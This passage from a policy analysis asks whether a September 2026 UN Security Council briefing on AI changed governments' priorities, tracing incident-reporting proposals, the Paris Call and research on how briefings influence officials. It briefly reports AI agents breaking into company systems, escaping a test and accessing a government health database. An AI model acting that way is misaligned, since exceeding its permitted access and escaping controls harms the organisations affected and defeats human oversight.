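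The UN's own plans may stop a finding from going further. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (2026), Bradley McNeil, a doctoral researcher at McMaster University in Canada, argues that the UN warns about a few firms' power over AI while promoting a rapid spread of AI that depends on those firms. He has traced the UN's documents on AI governance since 2019 and finds that in them the UN treats adoption as necessary for development and asks only how more countries can take part.

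McNeil argues that a country that wants AI in its hospitals and schools needs data centres, chips, models and engineers, and that the UN expects private investors to supply much of this. Even a data centre built by a local company may run on Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models, so the country gets more AI but little more control over it. He expects a proposed Global AI Fund to have the same problem if technology companies contribute computing power and training to it. He adds that the UN has dropped this warning before. A 2023 UN report raised concerns about the concentration of AI in a few corporations, but the Global Digital Compact that governments adopted a year later largely left them out.

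Later events in Geneva support him. On 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended, the new AI for Good Global Commission held its first meeting. It brings together heads of state, UN officials and company executives, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Tanner and colleagues report that the commission made it a priority to connect the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. This worthy aim would also give those three companies more customers.

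McNeil is less fair to the Panel. He presents the Global AI Fund as the Panel's response to concentration and criticises the Panel for not recommending reforms that would redistribute control. But the Panel doesn't make recommendations, and a UN advisory body had already proposed a global fund in 2024. He also contrasts spreading AI with reducing concentration a little too strictly. A country that runs publicly downloadable models on its own computers depends less on a foreign provider, though it will probably still need foreign chips.

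He is right about the agenda, though. The UN could easily take up access to AI because nearly every government wants it and companies are glad to supply it. Concentration is much harder to take up, because the governments best placed to address it are those of the United States and China, where the leading firms are.

### How states answered on 23 September 2026

When the Security Council met, every delegation heard the same four briefers. According to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026), the companies and the diplomats mostly agreed about the level of danger. But the five permanent members asked for very different things.

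| State | What its speaker emphasised | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The benefits of AI and the American lead | No pause and no new global structure; technology shared with partners |
| China | The dominance of a few powers | Open-source models, free choice of technology, public oversight of companies |
| Russia | Human control of AI | Controls that each state sets for itself; talks between governments, by consensus |
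| Britain | The companies' own warnings | One set of global standards, transparent companies, better defences against incidents |
| France | Capabilities that outrun people's ability to understand and control them | Common rules within the UN and a global governance mechanism |

Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the executives were telling governments that "it cannot be left to them" to prevent disaster. He promised to make control of AI central to the G20's discussions when Britain leads that group of large economies in 2027, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). This is the day's clearest example of a subject moving onto another meeting's agenda, though Britain had been working on the subject since Bletchley and might have chosen it without the briefing.

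The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI with the atom, which in his view the world had to regulate to gain the benefits and avoid the worst. 尚 and 谭 report that he urged states to write common rules and strengthen oversight within the UN. But a day earlier, President Emmanuel Macron had told the General Assembly that a race to build frontier models was already under way and that France meant to take part, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He also wanted countries to be able to audit models themselves instead of depending on "a handful of private actors".

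The United States saw rapid progress as a reason to continue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. He offered to share the benefits with allies and partners. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he would encourage AI, "not rein it in".

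A year of new evidence had barely changed this position. In September 2025 Kratsios had told the Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to control AI centrally, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The first two Key Updates, the second Safety Report, the UN Panel's report and the Hugging Face break-in all came after that speech.

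China's ambassador, Fu Cong, was mainly concerned about unequal power. He warned against "digital hegemony" and against cliques that force other countries to take sides, and he wanted every country to be free to choose its technology. His remedy, more open-source AI, is similar to Clément Delangue's. It also suits China, whose companies lead in models that anyone can download. Delangue was worried about companies as well as countries, and Fu partly shared that concern, asking technology companies to submit to public regulation.

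Russia's deputy ambassador began by calling for human control, as Bengio and Sam Altman had. But he said each state should decide what that control should be, and he wanted international dialogue to be inclusive, based on consensus and between governments. Any government could then block a common standard, and the companies and scientists who had just spoken would have no formal part in setting one. Russia and the United States started from opposite positions but reached a similar practical result, national control.

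Liberia, an elected member, made the fullest case that AI belongs before the Council. Its ambassador, Lewis Brown, said that any technology affecting warfare, sovereignty and stability between states falls "squarely within the purview of the Council". He said the Council shouldn't wait for a collapse before organising a defence, but he warned against too much regulation as well as too little.

Each of these governments could have understood the briefings correctly and still reached its position. AI is advancing quickly and a few American companies lead it, so the United States has an advantage to protect, China has American dominance to resist, and Britain has a danger to regulate. The briefers could establish that agents had escaped from a test, but they had no findings on how a government should weigh that escape against a lead over its rivals. More evidence of the same kind is unlikely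 to settle that question.

American policy changed only on AI incidents, and it changed outside the Council. President Xi Jinping arrived in Washington the same week, and Borenstein and Peltz (2026) report in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* that the two governments had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The Center on International Cooperation describes the result as a narrow US–China deal. Altman and Dario Amodei had asked the whole Council for something similar. The United States was evidently willing to exchange warnings with its main rival, but it refused any arrangement that the other 191 UN members could help run.

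## Judging whether a briefing changed priorities

On 25 September 2026, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had asked the Security Council for something similar two days earlier, but their briefing may not have prompted the agreement. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already been working on the channel with Chinese officials the weekend before the briefing.

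Governments would have paid more attention to AI in 2026 even if nobody had briefed them. AI agents broke into real companies' systems, developers released much more capable models, companies lobbied, and voters worried about their jobs. To judge whether a briefing changed governments' priorities, one has to estimate what they would have done without it.

One event can also cause both the briefing and the change in priorities. Tanner and colleagues reported in August that the UN Panel was planning thematic briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance measures work. The Panel's first brief, published in September, was about AI agents and loss of control. The Hugging Face break-in had very probably changed the Panel's priorities, and it could have changed governments' priorities directly too.

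### What would count as evidence

Timing is the easiest thing to check, and it is mainly useful for ruling out influence. A briefing can't have caused a position that a government already held. If the position came later, the briefing may have caused it, but so may anything else that happened in between. The relevant date is when officials settled the position, which is often weeks before they announced it.

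Wording that a declaration shares with a briefing is stronger evidence of influence if it is unusual. Almost anyone might write "safe and trustworthy AI", so finding it in a declaration means very little. If a declaration required companies to publish "full agent traces", as Clément Delangue suggested to the Council, it would be hard to explain the phrase unless it came from him or someone who had heard him. The absence of a phrase is weaker evidence that a briefing had no influence, because drafters rewrite what they borrow.

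Officials can also describe what changed their minds. They know things that documents leave out, such as who wrote their instructions and which ministry objected. But they may want to please the briefers or seem already well informed. Asking about particular sentences in their instructions, rather than whether the briefing was useful, helps.

The best evidence of a briefing's effect is a comparison with similar governments that did not get the briefing. Such a comparison is rarely possible because Council briefings are public and every government can read the main assessments.

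### Counting speeches and ranking subjects

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's general debate in September 2026. Four years earlier, only five delegations had raised it. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, gave these figures in his closing remarks and said more delegations had talked about AI than about climate change or human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026).

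This is good evidence that AI gets far more attention than it used to, but it doesn't help much in explaining why. The earlier debate took place in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the increase covers the whole period when most politicians first took an interest in AI. A count for every year would at least show whether the number jumped after a particular report or incident. The figure also gives a passing mention the same weight as an entire speech. Rahman himself said that the word "peace" had come before all others in the statements.

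*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) found that the delegations that mentioned AI also wanted different things, which a count of mentions doesn't show. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a UN convention on AI. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed a global hub so that no country would miss out on the basic benefits of AI. Pakistan supported calls to pace frontier AI but warned that pacing must not become "a new form of gatekeeping".

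Erdoğan and Lee spoke on 22 September, the day before the Council briefing, so it can't have influenced their speeches. Comparing speeches from before and after the briefing wouldn't isolate its effect, because presidents tend to speak in the first days of the debate and ministers later, and the two groups would differ anyway. Later speakers also had other reasons to mention AI. The Center on International Cooperation notes that on the day of the briefing, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Days before the session opened, António Guterres had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats.

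A ranking measures priorities better because people have to choose between them. In the consultations before the first Global Dialogue, governments ranked capacity-building first and most other groups ranked safety first. The consultations ran for six months, while the UN Panel published its report only five days before the Dialogue opened. The rankings therefore can't show what effect the report had, but they would be a useful baseline. The organisers could ask the same question before the second Dialogue in May 2027 and compare the answers of governments that responded both times.

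Anyone judging whether a briefing changed priorities would have to decide in advance which changes to count as influence. The Panel's report covers the concentration of computing power as well as safety, so a government that took it seriously might rank capacity-building even higher.

The testimony has similar limits. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private meeting that the Brookings Institution hosted in July 2026. Participants partly credited the major reports for converging views of risk, but one argued that the recent break-in at Hugging Face had made the risks more alarming, so the discussion offers some support for both explanations. It would have been more informative to ask participants which risks their governments had added to their plans after reading the reports, and which after the break-in.

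### Tracing shared incident reporting

Another method is to trace one proposal through dated documents. Shared reporting of AI incidents is a suitable proposal to trace because all four people who briefed the Council on 23 September wanted some version of it, and several agreements followed within weeks.

| Date | Event | What it means for the briefing's influence |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | California's frontier AI report favours systems for reporting harmful events | The idea was in print 15 months earlier |
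| 15–17 June 2026 | The G7's talks at Évian cover incident sharing | Governments were discussing it three months earlier |
| 19–20 September | Bessent works on an incident channel with Chinese officials | The channel was under negotiation before the briefing |
| 21 September | The channel awaits President Trump's decision | The briefing could only have affected his approval |
| 23 September | Four briefers urge the Council to act on incidents | – |
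| 25–26 September | Washington and Beijing announce the channel | Too soon for the briefing to have shaped it |
| 9 November | Governments and companies sign the Paris Call | The text mentions the Council meeting |
| 23 November | Guterres calls for a global framework within a year | Too general to connect with this proposal |

Others had discussed the idea before the briefers raised it. Bommasani and colleagues gave a full chapter of the California report to "adverse event reporting", which means collecting reports of harm after companies have released a model. Yoshua Bengio reviewed the draft in March 2025, a year and a half before he asked the Council for a shared reporting mechanism. At the Brookings meeting in July 2026, participants doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China cooperated on specific matters, such as responding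 to incidents that involve open-weight models, which anyone can download.

#### The US–China channel

The briefing deserves almost no credit for the US–China channel. Lawrence and Nitzberg (2026) reported on 21 September, in *Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement*, that the agreement was awaiting the president's decision. Nothing suggests that he approved it because of what he heard about the Council meeting, though that is possible.

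The wording of the announcements doesn't support the claim that the briefing changed priorities either. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments promising a "bilateral communication channel", which the White House says is for "SI incidents" and China's State Council says is for "AI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Bengio had asked for a common definition of an AI incident and Altman for a classification system, but Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel.

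#### The Paris Call

The Paris Call, which the Dutch government published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, is better evidence that a briefing had influence. The version on Government.nl lists the Council meeting of 23 September among the efforts that "laid the groundwork" for cooperation. Governments rarely acknowledge a briefing in writing like this. But the same sentence also lists the G7's Hiroshima process, the companies' promises at Seoul, the meeting at Évian and the call by 21 countries on 22 September. France hosted the Évian meeting, presided over the Council meeting and issued the Paris Call, so it had an obvious reason to present them as one series.

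Some of the wording is close to what the briefers wanted. Altman had asked for rapid systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and the signatories favour "rapid alert systems" and "recognize the value" of aligning on how to classify incidents. These are ordinary terms in cybersecurity, though, and the signatories commit to less than he requested, promising only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Delangue's more distinctive idea of compulsory agent traces is missing.

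Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists the briefers' own organisations as signatories: the companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, and Bengio's non-profit, LawZero. Any resemblance between the declaration and the briefers' speeches could therefore reflect what their organisations were willing to sign in Paris, rather than anything governments learned from the Council meeting.

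A simple comparison of governments would be misleading here. Three of the nine governments on the Dutch list, Bahrain, Britain and France, had seats on the Council in September. That is 20% of its 15 members, while six of the other 178 UN members signed, or about 3%. Governments that heard the briefing in the chamber were therefore about six times as likely to sign. But France was the host and Britain had worked on frontier AI since 2023, and without them the apparent effect depends on Bahrain alone.

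Researchers tracing such a text also need dated copies, because the published versions differ. Canada's version names six governments and ten companies and says the list is still open. The Dutch version, from the next day, names nine governments but only nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The Dutch page and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the French presidency's version, include verification among the areas that urgently need results, but Canada's does not. Amodei had asked the Council for verification systems, so whether the text matches his request on this point depends on which version the researcher uses.

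Signing the Paris Call also doesn't put a working incident-reporting system in place. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the Call lacks effective enforcement. The text sets no deadline for starting to report incidents.

Whether countries build such systems is a better measure than the number of signatures, and a baseline exists. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Fewer than 30% of them, so seven at most, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The organisation plans a report every year. If it assesses the same countries again in 2027, researchers can see which ones built reporting systems after the September briefing, and whether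 the Paris signatories did so more often than the rest, though the signatories may have been planning to do so anyway.

#### Guterres's November call

On 23 November, Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The deadline is the main new element, since he had already called for a global governance system in Geneva in July. A framework that broad would be consistent with almost any briefing, so his call adds little evidence that this one changed priorities.

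The briefing probably helped keep incident reporting prominent that autumn, and it gave the drafters in Paris a recent meeting to cite. Nothing in the dates suggests that it put the subject on any government's agenda.

### Categories that reached the law

Laws are more promising evidence than declarations because they go through dated drafts. California's SB 53, for instance, draws its risk categories from the Safety Report and from the report by Bommasani and colleagues, which recommended principles but did not argue for or against any bill.

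The circumstances were unusually favourable. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report himself in September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, and he would have to sign or veto the next one. Nobody at the Security Council has that kind of relationship with its briefers.

The influence of the two reports is also hard to separate, because the California report cites the Safety Report, whose chair reviewed a draft of the California report. According to the California report, lawmakers in Illinois and New York were already considering bills on transparency and safety protocols, so California might have passed a similar law without either report. A researcher could get a firmer answer by comparing the text of SB 53 before and after 17 June 2025, when the final California report came out, and asking the bill's drafters about each change.

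Participants in the Brookings meeting said the Safety Report's three categories of risk, which appear in Chinese AI law, are also driving efforts to track risks. The combination of all three is fairly distinctive, so borrowing is plausible. But not all Chinese experts use these categories. The World Internet Conference report, written mostly at institutions in Beijing, divides risks into five areas, including information integrity and critical systems.

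A government can easily adopt the Safety Report's categories but rank them differently, so borrowed categories are weak evidence that it also adopted the report's priorities. The Brookings participants disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before they saw evidence of AI that matches people at nearly everything. The World Internet Conference report describes crime, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns for now, and says that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are poorly understood.

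### An experiment with Brazilian mayors

The strongest evidence that informing officials can change policy comes from research unrelated to AI. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments that together covered 2,150 Brazilian municipalities.

The larger experiment involved 1,818 mayors attending a convention in Brasília. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. They did not invite the other 937. At the session, a local presenter explained what the letters say and what trials had found about their effect, and gave out a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether they were sending such letters.

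Among municipalities whose mayors were not invited to the session, 32% had adopted the policy. Attending raised the probability of adoption by 10 percentage points, or about a third. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came, so an invitation raised adoption by about four points on average. A secretariat that counts everyone on its mailing list as briefed should expect an effect closer to four points than ten.

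The smaller experiment measured the beliefs of 764 officials. They estimated how much an early childhood programme would help, and some of them then saw the results of a study. Officials changed their estimates more when the study was large, but about a quarter did not change them at all.

Hjort and colleagues found no increase in financial incentives for paying taxes on time. This suggests that the tax result didn't come simply from reminding mayors that taxes mattered, since a reminder should have led them to adopt other tax measures too. But the researchers can't rule out that a plain recommendation, without any research behind it, would have worked just as well.

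That possibility matters for AI assessments because the mayors learned about a remedy, a particular letter that brings in more tax and that they could send themselves. The UN Panel and the Safety Report mostly describe dangers and leave the remedy to governments. The Brazilian result is therefore weak evidence of whether describing a problem would lead anyone to act.

Sending a reminder letter is also much easier than pursuing a treaty priority. The letter costs little, benefits the mayor's own budget, and doesn't require persuading anyone abroad. A foreign minister who wants countries to report AI incidents to each other has to convince colleagues at home, then other governments, and probably the companies that hold the information. The minister may therefore believe a briefing completely and still make no progress.

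There are also too few countries to repeat the experiment properly. Suppose the UN invited a random half of its 193 members to a briefing, all of them attended, and 42% of the briefed countries then acted, compared with 32% of the others. That 10-point difference would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so an effect as large as the one in Brazil could easily be due to chance.

### The climate panel's record

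People who want more scientific advice on AI often point to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) proposes that a leading AI research conference learn from the panel. The paper says each of the panel's six assessments since 1988 has been "closely tied" to high-level climate policy, such as the Kyoto protocol and the Paris agreement, and credits the panel with broad changes in international practice.

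He asserts this influence without testing it. The reports and the agreements do coincide, but the panel's founding mandate, which he quotes, already included a request for elements of a possible climate convention. Governments were therefore thinking about a treaty when they created the panel, and that interest could explain both the reports and the agreements. Every government also received the same assessments, so there is no comparison group. The climate panel may well have been very influential, but an AI secretariat can't use its history to estimate how much influence to expect, or how much of the panel's influence came from letting governments approve the summaries.

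### A test for the next meeting

A secretariat that serves about 40 delegations could run a small experiment with two briefing papers of similar importance, for example one on AI agents that break instructions and one on models that fail in local languages. Every delegation would get both papers, but the order would vary between delegations. Urgent warnings should go to everyone at once and stay out of the experiment.

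1. A month before the meeting, before capitals write their instructions, ask each delegation to rank the same six subjects in confidence.
2. Write down what would count as success for each paper. Include one specific proposal in each, in words that no earlier text has used.
3. Draw lots. Send half the delegations the paper on agents and the other half the paper on languages. Send everyone the other paper after the opening speeches, before any negotiation starts.
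4. Have someone who doesn't know which delegation received which paper go through the speeches and record who raised each finding and what they asked for. Then, before the second papers go out, ask for the rankings again.
5. Interview some officials whose rankings changed and some whose rankings didn't. Ask who wrote their instructions and what else had happened that month.
6. Look for the two proposals in the next meeting's agenda, and in national measures a year or two later.

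Comparing 20 delegations that received the paper on agents with 20 that did not would detect only a large effect. If 12 of the first group and 4 of the second raised the subject, chance would produce a gap that big about 2% of the time. A gap of 6 against 4 could easily be due to chance. Delegations will also show each other their papers, which makes the gap smaller, so finding no gap would not prove that the briefing was useless. Both groups would hear about a new AI incident during the month, so it would be unlikely to create a false gap.
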